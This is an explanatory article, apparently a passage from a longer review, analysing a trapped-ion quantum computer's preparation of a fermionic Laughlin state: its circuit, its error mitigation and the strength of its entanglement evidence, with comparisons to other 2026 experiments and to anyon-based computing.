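The layer on the right acts first. Each layer has the form U_km = exp(−iβ_km h_km), where h_km is the matching term of the Hamiltonian, summed along the chain, and the angle β_km sets how strongly the layer acts. In practice, the computer applies the pieces of this sum one after another. U21 must come first because the starting pattern has no electrons two or four orbitals apart for U31 to move. Layers with m = 0 would only multiply the whole state by a phase, which has no measurable effect.

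All the gates in a layer share the same angle because the interaction is the same all along the chain. The circuit therefore has only five adjustable parameters, however long the chain is. An earlier experiment, *Observing ground-state properties of the Fermi-Hubbard model using a scalable algorithm*, also ran a short circuit with few parameters on 16 superconducting qubits, to study a different model of interacting electrons.

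The next step is to translate the layers into gates. Under the Jordan-Wigner transform, some hops pick up minus signs that require extra gates, but this doesn't happen in U21 and U31 because each electron moves only to the next orbital. Even so, a single hop of a pair becomes a sum of eight operations on four qubits, such as XXYY. Each letter acts on one qubit, and X and Y both flip it but differ in phase.

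Each of these operations normally takes six CNOT gates. Three collect information from the four qubits into one of them, that qubit is rotated, and the other three undo the collection. Eight operations would therefore take 48 gates. But the eight commute, so they can be done in any order without changing the result. Shen's team ordered them so that successive operations differed as little as possible, which allowed many of the gates between them to cancel and reduced the total to 17.

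The total for six electrons follows almost entirely from these figures, if each term that moves no electrons takes the usual two gates.

| Layer | Terms in a 16-orbital chain | Two-qubit gates per term | Gates in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U21 | 5 | 17 | 85 |
| U30 | 13 | 2 | 26 |
| U31 | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| U10 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| U20 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| All five | 59 | – | 373 |

Shen and colleagues report 369 gates, so the software that compiled the circuit probably removed a few more. U21 has only five terms because it acts only on the groups present in the starting pattern. Moving the cutoff from 3 to 4 requires U31, which accounts for more than half of the gates. A cutoff at 5 would add two more hopping layers, V41 and V32, with 11 terms each. At 17 or more gates per term, they would at least double the gate count.

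### Tuning the circuit on an ordinary computer

To choose the angles, Shen's team simulated the 16-qubit circuit without noise on an ordinary computer and calculated its energy exactly. A standard search routine then adjusted the five angles to lower the energy. To avoid getting stuck at a poor solution, the program started from 50 random sets of angles, and from each one it altered its solution and searched again up to 100 times.

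The best circuit had a state fidelity of 0.93 with the exact Laughlin state. It was unlikely to do much better than the shortened Hamiltonian's 0.95, because its layers came from the same terms. Checking fidelity separately was worthwhile because a lower energy does not guarantee a better state. In some of Wecker and colleagues' tests, the overlap with the true ground state fell as the energy fell.

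The published angles, in radians, are β21 = 11.751, β30 = 12.573, β31 = 12.219, β10 = 4.732 and β20 = 10.972. Adding or removing whole turns of 2π has no effect. With whole turns removed, β21 is −0.82, which turns an isolated 1001 into 0110 with a probability of about 53%. β31, the angle for U31, is −0.35, which contracts an isolated 10001 with a probability of about 12%.

These hops produce imaginary amplitudes, but the Laughlin state requires real, negative ones. The layers U10 and U20 correct this. Both angles are very close to three quarters of a turn, so the layers multiply a configuration's amplitude by roughly i for every pair of electrons one or two orbitals apart.

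The remaining angle, β30, is only 0.007 more than two whole turns, so by the published formula U30 does almost nothing. The team could probably have left out its 26 gates and slightly reduced the noise, since every gate on the machine adds some.

The team therefore knew both the settings and the correct output before it used any quantum hardware. This is an advantage in a first test, because any disagreement must come from the machine. The quantum computer's task was to run a circuit that an ordinary computer had already simulated thousands of times, not to discover the state or solve for it.

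### Does the method scale?

Shen and colleagues list gate counts for larger systems in their preprint.

| Electrons | Qubits | Two-qubit gates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 369 |
| 8 | 22 | 543 |
| 10 | 28 | 711 |
| 12 | 34 | 883 |

Each additional pair of electrons adds about 170 gates, so the count grows linearly. The March 2025 preprint described the required resources as a whole as scaling linearly, with a fixed number of parameters. In the more careful 2026 journal version, *Realizing the fermionic Laughlin state on a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Shen, Lin and colleagues make clear that the figures are for one pass through the five layers and that larger systems need more passes.

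This is because correlations spread through a circuit of short-range gates at a limited speed. If the chain gets longer but the number of layers stays the same, distant parts of it cannot become properly entangled. Shen's team expects the number of repetitions to grow at least in proportion to the system's size. Each repetition also gets longer, so the total number of gates grows at least as the square of the size. If twelve electrons needed two repetitions, for example, the circuit would have about 1,770 gates, nearly five times as many as for six.

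In Wecker and colleagues' tests on the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop on a grid and repel each other when they share a site, three repetitions gave a state fidelity of 0.99 on six sites but only 0.41 on twelve. The twelve-site grid needed seven repetitions to reach 0.85 and nineteen to reach 0.99. That case was unusually hard because many states tied for the lowest energy at the starting point, so these numbers don't predict how many repetitions the Laughlin state would need.

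Shen's team used the angles from the six-electron system unchanged on systems of up to ten electrons. The state fidelity fell as the system grew, and tuning the larger circuits separately did not raise it. The limit therefore seems to come from the single repetition and the missing terms, not the choice of angles.

Some of this decline is unavoidable because state fidelity compares whole wavefunctions, so small errors in different places compound. If every six electrons contributed a factor of 0.93, a system of 60 would have a state fidelity of 0.48, even if each part were as accurate as before. Local measurements are a fairer test for large systems. In the simulations, the average errors in electron density and in the correlations between pairs of orbitals stayed roughly constant from six to ten electrons. This supports the claim that the angles transfer well for local properties, but it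 is weak evidence about entanglement across a much longer chain.

The cylinder's shape is another limitation for larger systems. At a fixed circumference of L = 10 magnetic lengths, a system of twelve electrons would be more than 21 magnetic lengths long, about twice its circumference, and adding more electrons would lengthen it further. *Toward Quantum Utility in Correlated Topological Matter* (Expósito, Aseginolaza and colleagues, 2026) calls the Washington experiment a major step but notes that cylinder methods emphasize a nearly one-dimensional limit. That criticism barely applies to six electrons at L = 10, but it applies more to larger systems with the same circumference.

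To keep both dimensions equal, the circumference would have to grow with the square root of the number of orbitals, to about 14.6 for twelve electrons. The rings would then lie closer together, and electrons would interact across more of them. As the first table shows, V41 would be stronger than V21, and V40 would be one of the strongest terms, but the five-layer circuit includes neither V41 nor V40. The number of important terms per orbital grows roughly as L², so if the system grows in both directions, the number of gates in even one repetition would grow roughly as the square of the number of electrons.

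Transferred angles can still serve as a starting point for further tuning. But once a system is too large to simulate, the tuning has to use energies measured on the quantum computer. Wecker and colleagues point out that the error in such an energy falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

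## Running the circuit on noisy hardware and checking the state

Shen's team ran the circuit on two of IonQ's trapped-ion computers through Amazon Braket. The March 2025 preprint reports the team's measurements on the first, Aria-1, of where the electrons sit and how their positions are related. The team later used a newer machine, Forte-1, to test for topological entanglement. Shen and colleagues describe that test in a post on Amazon's quantum computing blog.

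### How much noise to expect

| | Aria-1 | Forte-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 25 | 36 |
| Average two-qubit gate fidelity | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Chance that 300 gates all work | 1% | 41% |
| What the team measured | density and correlations | entanglement entropy |
| Runs | 5,000 | 200 settings with 300 runs each |

A gate fidelity of 98.5% means roughly that each gate works 98.5% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that 300 gates all work is 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 1%. The team used 300 because about 300 of the 369 gates can affect any one qubit. The chance that all 369 work is 0.4%.

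Other errors matter much less. On the day of the Aria-1 run, single-qubit gates had an average fidelity of 99.97%, and the machine read each qubit correctly 99.44% of the time, so all 16 readings would be right in about 91% of runs.

Gate fidelities on Forte machines vary. *Pathfinding quantum simulations of neutrinoless double-β decay* reports a median of 99.3%, rather than 99.7%, for another experiment on a Forte machine. At 99.3%, only 12% of runs would get through 300 gates without an error. According to the same paper, a two-qubit gate takes about 950 microseconds. If the gates run one after another, Shen's circuit takes a third of a second, and 60,000 runs take nearly six hours.

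### Debiasing

Some errors repeat in every run. If the laser pulse for one pair of ions is always slightly too weak, for example, extra runs do not average the error away. IonQ's remedy, debiasing, is to run many versions of a circuit that would all give the same results on a perfect machine. *Enhancing quantum computer performance via symmetrization* (Maksymov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains how to make these versions. One way is to assign the qubits to different ions. Another is to replace a gate with its reverse and add single-qubit flips to compensate, so that a weak pulse pushes the result the opposite way. The repeated errors then largely cancel across the versions, but random errors do not.

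The results can be averaged or put to a vote, in which an outcome counts only if several versions produce it. In a test on an Aria machine, Maksymov's team ran a 13-qubit addition with one correct answer. Voting raised that answer's share from 1.5% to 95%, while averaging left it unchanged. But voting exaggerates common outcomes, so it would distort a Laughlin state, which is spread over hundreds of configurations with unequal probabilities. Averaging is safer for such broad outputs, and it improved the team's measure of accuracy by up to a factor of two on variational circuits.

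With debiasing alone, Shen's density measurements had roughly the right shape but drifted towards 0.5 electrons per orbital, the value for a completely scrambled register.

### Postselection

Shen's team then discarded results that a working circuit could not have produced. Every layer conserves the number of electrons and their centre of mass. The starting pattern has six electrons, and their positions, numbered from 0 to 15, add up to 45, so any result with a different number of electrons or a different total must contain an error.

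A four-orbital example shows what these checks catch. The correct pattern here is 1001, with two electrons at positions 0 and 3.

| Faulty result | Electrons | Sum of positions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 3 | 5 | discard |
| 1010 | 2 | 2 | discard |
| 0110 | 2 | 3 | keep |

The last result passes because the circuit's own hops also produce it. A hop that is slightly too strong or too weak therefore gives the wrong probabilities without breaking either rule. Errors in the phases of the amplitudes can also pass. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) describes this as a general limit of such checks, which do not remove errors that respect the conservation laws.

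According to *Quantum Error Mitigation* (2022), extra gates for checking a symmetry can add errors of their own. Shen's checks need no extra gates, because an ordinary reading of all 16 qubits gives both quantities. But the checks discard most of the data, since only about 10% of the 5,000 runs passed, leaving around 500.

That 10% also gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. Fewer than 1% of random 16-digit strings pass both checks, so if 1% of the runs had been error-free and the rest random, less than 2% would have passed. Because 10% passed, many faulty runs were not random, more than 1% of the runs were error-free, or both. If the 1% estimate was right, about nine in ten of the retained runs contained an error that the checks missed, though many such errors could still be harmless for a particular measurement.

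### Raised density at the edges

Each orbital in the interior of a Laughlin liquid holds a third of an electron on average. At that density, 16 orbitals would hold only 5.33 of the six electrons. The remaining two-thirds of an electron is split evenly, with a third near each end of the cylinder.

After debiasing and postselection, the team found that the density was highest near orbitals 0 and 15, oscillated further in, and became fairly level in the interior, at close to one-third. The values agreed well with exact diagonalization. With 500 runs, the statistical uncertainty for an interior orbital is about 0.02.

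Postselection guarantees part of this agreement. Keeping only results with six electrons fixes the average density at 6/16, or 0.375, so it would remove the drift towards 0.5 even if the retained results were random. Postselection does not produce the raised edges, because random strings that pass both checks give a nearly flat density.

The preprint calls the raised density a sign of chiral edge modes, disturbances that travel along an edge in only one direction. A density measurement at one moment cannot show their direction. Level density in the interior also does not prove that the liquid is incompressible, which would require measuring the energy needed to add charge.

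A different state can also produce a similar density. One example is the exact ground state of the cutoff-3 model that Shen's team rejected. *Matrix-Product Ansatz for Excited States of Fractional Quantum Hall Systems* (2013) writes this state as a product of small matrices. For 16 orbitals at L = 10, it has about 0.50 electrons in each of the three orbitals at either end, 0.23 to 0.27 in each of the next three on each side, and 0.36 to 0.41 in each of the middle four. The density has the same general features, although the state's fidelity with the Laughlin state is only 0.8.

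### The correlation hole

The second test asks whether an electron in one orbital makes an electron nearby less likely. For orbitals i and j, the team calculated

C(i, j) = ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩ − ⟨nᵢ⟩⟨nⱼ⟩

Here n is 1 for an occupied orbital and 0 for an empty one, and the angle brackets mean an average over runs. If the two orbitals are independent, C is zero. If each is occupied a third of the time but the two are never occupied at once, C is −1/9, or about −0.11. The team averaged C over all pairs at the same distance, leaving out the two orbitals nearest each end.

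The result was clearly negative at distances below four orbitals, a dip that physicists call the correlation hole. At L = 10, four orbitals span about 2.5 magnetic lengths. At medium distances C oscillated, and from seven orbitals on it quickly fell to zero, as expected for a liquid with no long-range pattern. The positions of the peaks and dips and the width of the hole matched those from exact diagonalization.

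Fixing the number of electrons makes any two orbitals slightly anticorrelated, but only by about −0.016 on average for random strings of six electrons. This effect is too weak to explain a pronounced hole, and it would extend beyond four orbitals.

In the cutoff-3 state, C averages about −0.02, −0.10 and −0.05 at distances of one, two and three orbitals, then turns slightly positive at four. Repulsion alone can produce a hole, so finding one does not identify the state. The close numerical match with the exact values is stronger evidence.

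A more basic limitation is that both tests use only readings of which orbitals are occupied, so they depend on the probabilities of the configurations and not on their phases. The circuit's last two layers, U10 and U20, change only the phases. Without them, a perfect machine would give the same density and correlations, but the state would be wrong. An ordinary computer program that drew configurations at random with the right probabilities would also pass both tests, without any entanglement.

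### Topological entanglement entropy

The third test looks for entanglement directly. The team chose six neighbouring qubits in the middle of the chain and measured their second-order Rényi entropy,

S = −ln Tr(ρ²)

where ρ describes the state of those six qubits alone. The quantity Tr(ρ²), called the purity, is 1 if the six qubits have a definite quantum state of their own. It is lower if they are entangled with the rest of the chain, and reaches its minimum of 1/64 when they look completely random. S therefore runs from 0 to about 4.16.

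In a liquid like this one, most of the entanglement comes from electrons near the boundary of the region, so S grows in proportion to the boundary's length. A topologically ordered state also has a constraint that links the whole boundary, which lowers the entropy by a constant γ at each cut. This constant is the topological entanglement entropy, and theory relates it to the types of anyon the state can have:

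γ = ln D,  D = √(Σ dₐ²)

The sum runs over the types of anyon, and dₐ is the quantum dimension of each type, which is always 1 in a Laughlin state. The one-third state has three types, with charges of 0, e/3 and 2e/3. A particle with charge 3e/3 is an ordinary electron, which does not count as a new type. This gives D = √3 and γ = ln √3, or about 0.55, which matches the general formula *Entanglement entropy in fermionic Laughlin states* gives for a Laughlin state at filling 1/m, γ = ½ ln m.

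A region in the middle of a cylinder has a cut on each side, so the constant counts twice:

S = αL − 2 ln √3 ≈ αL − 1.10

Here α depends on details of the state. The team measured S at several circumferences L, fitted a straight line to the points and extended it to L = 0, where an ideal Laughlin state should give −1.10.

Orbital occupations alone aren't enough to measure S, so Shen's team used a method that Brydges, Elben and colleagues developed in *Probing entanglement entropy via randomized measurements* (2018). Before each reading, the machine applies a separate random rotation to every qubit. For a single qubit, let p be the probability of reading 1 after the rotation. p varies widely between rotations if the qubit is in a definite state, but is always one-half if the qubit is maximally entangled with others. The purity is the average of 2 − 6p(1 − p) over the rotations, which is 1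 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. For several qubits, the formula also uses the number of digits that differ between pairs of results.

Shen's team used 200 sets of random rotations and repeated each 300 times. The fitted constant was −0.92 ± 0.17 (68% confidence interval). A noiseless simulation of the circuit gave −1.09. The team attributes a slight upward drift in the measured entropies to hardware noise.

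### How strong is the entropy evidence?

The fitted constant is more than five standard errors from zero, the ideal value for a state without topological order. It is about one standard error from −1.10, the value for the one-third Laughlin state, and 1.3 from −0.69, the value for a state with D = √2. The measurement is therefore evidence of topological order, but does not by itself single out the Laughlin state.

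Noise complicates even that conclusion because it raises entropy, just as entanglement does. The team could not use its conservation checks here, since random rotations change the number of ones in a result. If 41% of the runs were free of errors and any error scrambled all six qubits, S would rise by roughly 1.5. The reported drift was much smaller, so most errors must have scrambled the state less than that, or mitigation must have removed some of their effect. If noise raises S equally at every circumference, it raises the fitted constant by the same amount, which fits the direction of the difference between −1.09 and −0.92. If the effect of noise varies with circumference, it also changes the slope of the fitted line and can shift the constant either way.

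Measuring the whole register would help to separate the two. Brydges and colleagues explain that if part of a system has higher entropy than the whole, that part must be entangled with the rest. In their ten-qubit experiment, they confirmed this for every way of dividing the qubits into two groups. But the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of qubits. For an error of 0.12 in the purity, their formula for simple unentangled states gives about 6,000 runs for six qubits and about 1.5 million for 16.

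The small size of the system is a bigger concern. In *Entanglement Scaling of Fractional Quantum Hall states through Geometric Deformations*, Läuchli, Bergholtz and Haque (2010) calculated the entropy of the one-third Laughlin state with up to 39 orbitals on a torus. The entropy began to grow roughly linearly at L ≈ 7, but the line's intercept oscillated until L reached about 12. Their best estimate of γ, from around L = 18, was 0.565, about 3% above the ideal value.

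Their method also needs a region wide enough for its two boundaries to be independent. Shen's region always has six orbitals, so its width, 12π/L, shrinks as the cylinder gets wider. Each orbital is about one magnetic length wide, and the region is 3.8 magnetic lengths wide at L = 10 and 3.1 at L = 12, where clean scaling begins. The noiseless circuit's −1.09 is closer to the ideal than Läuchli's result from a much larger system, so the match is probably partly due to chance.

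The cutoff-3 state shows how much the choice of circumferences can matter. Its exact formula gives these entropies for the middle six of 16 orbitals:

| L | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A straight line through the first three points has an intercept of −1.08, almost exactly the value for a Laughlin state. But the entropy then stops growing, and a line through the last four points has an intercept of about +0.3. A fit on thin cylinders can therefore give a negative intercept just because the entropy starts near zero and then rises. To distinguish the two states, a fit has to include circumferences near 10 or above, where the Laughlin state's entropy keeps growing.

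*Spurious Long-range Entanglement and Replica Correlation Length* (2016) proves that some states without topological order also give a misleading nonzero constant in this kind of cylinder fit. *Spurious topological entanglement entropy from subsystem symmetries* (2018) finds similar false signals in another common method, which combines the entropies of several regions. These examples depend on special symmetries and hidden order along the cut, and there is no particular reason to expect these in Shen's circuit.

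Shen's team counts the preparation as successful only if all three tests agree. This is sensible because the entropy test is sensitive to phases that the density and correlation tests don't detect, while those two tests give a more detailed check than a single fitted constant can. But the density and correlations were measured on Aria-1 and the entropy on Forte-1, so the three results do not all come from the same runs. Together with the circuit's known design, they make a good case that the hardware produced a recognizable, noisy version of a small Laughlin state, though the evidence for topological order is weaker.

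### No quantum advantage

Agreement with exact diagonalization shows that the circuit and the error mitigation methods work together on a problem with a known answer. It is not evidence of a quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer calculated that answer more accurately than either quantum computer did.

A somewhat larger experiment would not change this. In 2010, Läuchli's team used exact diagonalization on 13 electrons in 39 orbitals, a calculation involving 208 million configurations. The largest circuit in Shen's gate counts has only 12 electrons in 34 orbitals.

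Approximate methods can handle larger systems. A matrix product state stores a wavefunction as a chain of matrices, whose size depends on the entanglement between neighbouring parts of the chain. Zaletel and Mong showed in *Exact Matrix Product States for Quantum Hall Wave Functions* (2012) that Laughlin states can be written exactly as matrix product states on finite and infinite cylinders. For *Matrix-Product-State Algorithm for Finite Fractional Quantum Hall Systems* (2014), Liu and Bhatt wrote a program that finds the ground states of various quantum Hall systems on finite cylinders without starting from a known wavefunction.

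The matrices need at least about exp(S) rows. For 100 electrons on a cylinder whose length equals its circumference, Läuchli's growth rate gives S ≈ 6 at one cut, so the minimum is about 430 rows. Accurate calculations need more, and the number rises exponentially with the circumference, so very wide cylinders become impractical. But an ordinary computer can handle far more than six electrons before reaching that point.

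The University of Washington says such phenomena are difficult for traditional computers or AI systems and that quantum computers are "naturally suited to the task". That fairly describes some quantum Hall problems, but not this one. Simulating changes over time would make a stronger case for quantum hardware, because disturbing a system can make its entanglement grow until matrix product states become too large. Shen and colleagues list several such experiments as future directions, including moving anyons around one another and following disturbances along the edge.

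## Other ways to make such states, and their use for quantum computing

The fermionic Laughlin state is not new, although Shen and colleagues call it "a fundamentally new quantum state" in a post on Amazon's quantum computing blog. Experimenters first saw its effects in a semiconductor in 1982, and several groups later made small versions from atoms and light. The Washington team's advance was to prepare the fermionic state on a digital quantum processor, which builds states by applying gates.

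### Earlier Laughlin states

Laughlin's wavefunction also has a version for bosons, in which the exponent in the product is even instead of odd. The simplest choice, 2, gives a state at one-half filling instead of one-third.

Most of the earlier experiments used bosons. In 2020 a team made Laughlin states from light. Léonard, Kim and colleagues (2023) used bosonic atoms in *Realization of a fractional quantum Hall state with ultracold atoms*, with only two atoms on 16 lattice sites according to Physics World's *Fractional quantum Hall state appears in ultracold atoms*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used an array of superconducting circuits in *Realization of fractional quantum Hall state with interacting photons*. Later that year, Lunt, Hill and colleagues (2024) used fermions in *Realization of a Laughlin State of Two Rapidly Rotating Fermions*, holding two atoms in an optical tweezer,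 a tightly focused laser beam.

In these analog experiments, the particles themselves form the state. Atoms and photons have no electric charge, so experimenters must imitate the effect of a magnetic field, for example by rotating the atoms. In a digital processor, the qubits only record which orbitals are occupied, so the same machine can represent bosons or fermions, on a cylinder or a sphere, by running different circuits.

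In March 2025, Shen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a "genuine" fermionic Laughlin state on a quantum processor. The word "genuine" matters because Kirmani, Wang and colleagues had already prepared a related state with two quasiholes, which are mobile deficits of charge in a Laughlin liquid. Their paper, *Braiding fractional quantum Hall quasiholes on a superconducting quantum processor* (2023), used a simplified model that applies to thin cylinders. *Preparation of a Laughlin-like fractional Chern insulator on a superconducting quantum processor* (Dutkiewicz, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) counts that work among the fermionic Laughlin states made on processors.

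Whether the Washington state was the first therefore depends on whether a thin cylinder counts. A good reason to exclude it is that electrons on a thin cylinder largely follow a fixed pattern. The safer claim is that the team was the first to prepare the fermionic state on a digital processor for a cylinder about as long as it is wide.

### Five preparations from 2026

A sphere has no edges, and a small Laughlin state on it is unusually simple. Three electrons in seven orbitals have 35 possible configurations, but only five have the right centre of mass:

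|Ψ⟩ = (|1001001⟩ + |0101010⟩ − |0011100⟩ − √2 |1000110⟩ − √2 |0110001⟩) / √7

In June, Wu and colleagues published a circuit that writes these five amplitudes directly, without a Hamiltonian. It works like a decision tree. The first rotation gives the first qubit a 3/7 probability of being 1, which is the combined share of the two configurations that begin with 1, and later rotations divide each branch further. The circuit needs 14 CNOT gates and is exact without noise. A variational circuit for the same state needed 32 and reached a state fidelity of 0.979.

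Wu's team only simulated the circuit. The circuit suits small systems best, because the number of configurations with the right centre of mass rises from five for three electrons to 18 for four and 338 for six. The team's ten-orbital version already needs gates with up to three control qubits.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Coherence and Controlled Quasihole Motion in a Fermionic Laughlin State*, ran the seven-orbital circuit on superconducting qubits in November. They reconstructed the whole state by tomography, which combines measurements along different axes of every qubit. The raw state fidelity was 0.662. About 75% of the state had the right number of electrons and centre of mass, and within that part the fidelity was 0.886. Postselection cannot catch the remaining 11% error in that part.

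Tomography is a stronger test than the density and correlation measurements in the Washington experiment because it also reveals the phases of the amplitudes, but full tomography would have been impractical for the Washington team. The standard method measures each qubit along three axes in every combination, which takes 2,187 settings for seven qubits and 43 million for sixteen. The Washington circuit's state fidelity of 0.93 came from a noiseless simulation, so it is not comparable with Zhao's 0.662.

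Zhao's team also added a flux quantum, and with it an eighth orbital, to create a quasihole at the sphere's north pole. The density dipped there as expected. The total missing charge of e/3 is weaker evidence because it follows from the number of electrons. A uniform liquid at that flux would hold 10/3 electrons, and the team kept only results with three. More convincing evidence would come from a larger system, where the missing charge would level off near e/3 at some distance from the quasihole.

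The team then moved the quasihole around a circle 30° from the pole. An ideal state would pick up a phase of 0.402π. The gates only approximate this motion, so with twelve stops along the circle, a noiseless machine would give 0.381π. The team obtained (0.381 ± 0.014)π. It calculated the phase from the dominant component of each reconstructed state, which filters out much of the noise. The quasihole did not circle another quasihole, so the phase reflects the area inside the path and does not measure the effect of exchanging anyons.

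On a torus, the one-third liquid has three ground states of equal energy, a sign of topological order. Expósito and colleagues looked for all three in July, using two electrons in six orbitals. They tuned a circuit to lower the energy, then repeated the search with a penalty for resembling any state they had already found. Unlike the Washington team, they tuned the circuit with energies measured on the quantum processor itself, an IBM Heron.

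Their best energy estimates after error mitigation were 0.056, 0.197 and 0.129 for the three ground states, compared with an exact value of zero and a gap of 0.703 to the next level. In a noiseless simulation with the same settings, between 88% and 97% of each state lay within the true ground states. An accurate energy estimate does not guarantee an accurate state. For the next level, the estimated energy was 0.710, close to the exact 0.703, but only 61% of the simulated state belonged to that level.

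Dutkiewicz and colleagues came closest to the physics of twisted MoTe2. In October they prepared a fractional Chern insulator, though one made of bosons, with four particles on a 4×4 lattice. Their circuit has 264 two-qubit gates, but many run at the same time, so its depth (the number of successive layers of two-qubit gates) is only 44. They ran it 60,000 times on an IBM Nighthawk processor and kept only the results with four particles, a third of the total. They estimate that 46% of those were free of errors, or about 15% of all runs. The expected share of error-free runs for the Washington circuit on Aria-1 is roughly 1%.

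The weakness of this method is the tuning. The team adjusted 328 settings to match a target state it had already calculated exactly, whereas the Washington circuit has five settings and needs only the energy. But Dutkiewicz's team also measured a current, which density cannot show. In a three-particle state with two quasiholes, the current circulated around the quasiholes with a strength of −0.19 ± 0.06, compared with −0.30 for a noiseless circuit. The sign gives the direction of flow, so this is direct evidence of chirality.

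Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the largest registers, in *A fractional quantum Hall factory on quantum processors*. In August they reported 18 families of quantum Hall states on IBM Heron processors with 156 qubits. All their circuits start from the thin cylinder. For the Laughlin state, they used the chain that Rahmani and colleagues proposed in 2020. With six electrons, this chain takes 42 two-qubit gates instead of the Washington circuit's 369, but prepares the less accurate cutoff-3 state.

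The circuit forms a chain because neighbouring groups share an electron and cannot both contract. Other quantum Hall states have frozen patterns with clusters of electrons, such as 11001100 or 1110011100. In these states, the last electron of one cluster contracts with the first electron of the next. No electron takes part in two contractions, so they can all run at once and the circuit's depth does not have to grow with the system. For a state with clusters of three, the depth stayed at three layers from 8 to 118 qubits.

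Many of the clustered states have non-Abelian anyons, so some of the most exotic states need the shortest circuits. The circuits are short because of the clustering rather than the type of anyon, since one non-Abelian state in the collection, at one-quarter filling, needs the same kind of chain as the Laughlin state.

Xu's team went up to 104 electrons on 154 qubits, but the evidence gets weaker as the systems grow. At 153 qubits, as few as 0.3% of runs for the three-electron clusters passed the conservation checks, mainly because of errors in reading the qubits. The main test at these sizes was whether the density had a peak at every position in the frozen pattern. A register set to that pattern by single-qubit flips, with no entanglement, would also pass. On a thin cylinder, the true state differs little from the pattern anyway. For pairs at L = 5, the team's formula implies that each junction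 between clusters differs from the pattern less than 1% of the time.

The quality figures in the table measure different things, and only Zhao's is a state fidelity measured on hardware.

| Study | Particles | Geometry | Qubits | Two-qubit gates or depth | Quality | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, June | 3 electrons | sphere | 7 | 14 gates | exact without noise | none, simulated |
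| Expósito and colleagues, July | 2 electrons | torus | 6 | – | 88–97% within the ground states, without noise | IBM Heron |
| Xu and colleagues, August, Laughlin state | up to 12 electrons | thin cylinder | 16–34 | 42–115 gates, depth grows with size | 2–60% of runs kept | IBM Heron |
| Xu and colleagues, August, clusters of three | up to 93 electrons | thin cylinder | 8–153 | depth 3–6 | 0.3–93% of runs kept | IBM Heron |
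| Dutkiewicz and colleagues, October | 4 bosons | 4×4 lattice, torus | 16 | 264 gates, depth 44 | 0.95 without noise; 46% of kept runs error-free | IBM Nighthawk |
| Zhao and colleagues, November | 3 electrons | sphere | 7 | 14 gates before adapting to the chip | state fidelity 0.662, measured | superconducting qubits |

### Why the one-third state's anyons cannot compute

The Amazon post says topological phases of matter can "enable next-generation computing". The idea is to store information in anyons and calculate by moving them around one another. Physicists call this braiding, because the particles' paths through time wind around each other like strands of hair. The result depends on which particle went around which, not on the exact route, so a disturbance that nudges an anyon slightly off course does no harm as long as the paths still wind the same way.

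For this to work, braiding has to change the stored information. Taking one anyon of the one-third state all the way around another multiplies the wavefunction by e^(2πi/3), twice the phase shift of a swap. On a plane or a sphere, these anyons have only one state when their positions are fixed, so braiding can only multiply that state by a number. A gate on a qubit needs at least two states to act on. The anyons are called Abelian because the order of the braids does not matter, since numbers give the same product in any order.

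A phase that applies to the whole state has no observable effect on its own, so measuring it takes an interference experiment. Kirmani and colleagues added an extra qubit in a superposition of 0 and 1, and designed the circuit so that only one value triggers the braid. The braid then shifts the phase between the two parts of the superposition, and measuring the extra qubit along a suitable axis reveals the shift. The experiment measures a property of the anyons and does not use them for computation.

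The three ground states on a torus could store a three-level unit of information, but carrying anyons around the torus provides far less than a universal set of gates, one that can build any quantum operation. Carrying an anyon around in one direction multiplies each state by a different phase, and carrying it around in the other direction turns each state into the next. No combination of these moves can turn one of the three states into a superposition of two.

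Abelian states can still be useful for storage. The surface code, a leading method of quantum error correction, is based on an Abelian state called the toric code. It uses methods beyond braiding to perform gates.

### What non-Abelian anyons would add

Non-Abelian anyons have several states even when their positions are fixed. The Moore–Read state, with the frozen pattern 11001100, is the leading candidate to describe a quantum Hall state observed at filling 5/2. Four of its quasiholes, each with a charge of e/4, share two states, enough for one qubit. Braiding them multiplies those states by a matrix, and the order of the braids matters because the product of matrices generally depends on their order.

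Xu and colleagues tested this behaviour for the Moore–Read state. Theory predicts that two versions of a quasihole pair should acquire phases that differ by π. The team measured differences of 3.10 ± 0.03 and 3.02 ± 0.03 radians, close to the predicted 3.14. However, the team had already calculated the quasiholes' motion on an ordinary computer and compressed it into a four-qubit circuit. The experiment therefore confirms that the processor carried out this precalculated operation, but it does not show that anyons moved through a large quantum Hall liquid.

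Even non-Abelian braiding may not be enough for general-purpose quantum computing. Braiding Moore–Read quasiholes gives only a limited set of gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Braiding alone can perform any quantum operation if it uses Fibonacci anyons, named after the sequence that counts their states. *Non-Abelian braiding of Fibonacci anyons with a superconducting processor* (2024) and *Realizing string-net condensation* both report braiding these anyons on superconducting processors, and the second reports 94% accuracy in measuring their charges. Both experiments used lattice models designed to host such anyons, not quantum Hall states.

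The drawback is that Fibonacci states are much harder to realize than simpler non-Abelian ones, as Lo, Lyons and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Gates from Braiding and Fusing Anyons on Quantum Hardware*. They add that theorists suspect the shortcuts that work for the simpler states offer no scalable way to prepare Fibonacci states.

### Universal gates on a Quantinuum processor

Lo's team therefore chose a simpler state and added fusion, bringing two anyons together and measuring what is left. Carlos Mochon proposed this combination in 2003, according to Williams in *Braided, exotic particles could build reliable, universal quantum computers*. *Universal Quantum Computation with the S3 Quantum Double* (2025) gives explicit circuits for it. The experiment appeared in *Nature* in July 2026.

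The state is built on S3, the group of six rotations and reflections that leave an equilateral triangle unchanged. The team used a 3×3 grid wrapped into a torus, with a six-level unit on each of its 18 edges. Each unit takes three qubits, so the full grid used 54 qubits on Quantinuum's H2 trapped-ion processor. The team measured the conditions that define the ideal state and, from the results, put the fidelity between 0.970 and 0.988 per edge, or between about 0.58 and 0.80 for the whole state.

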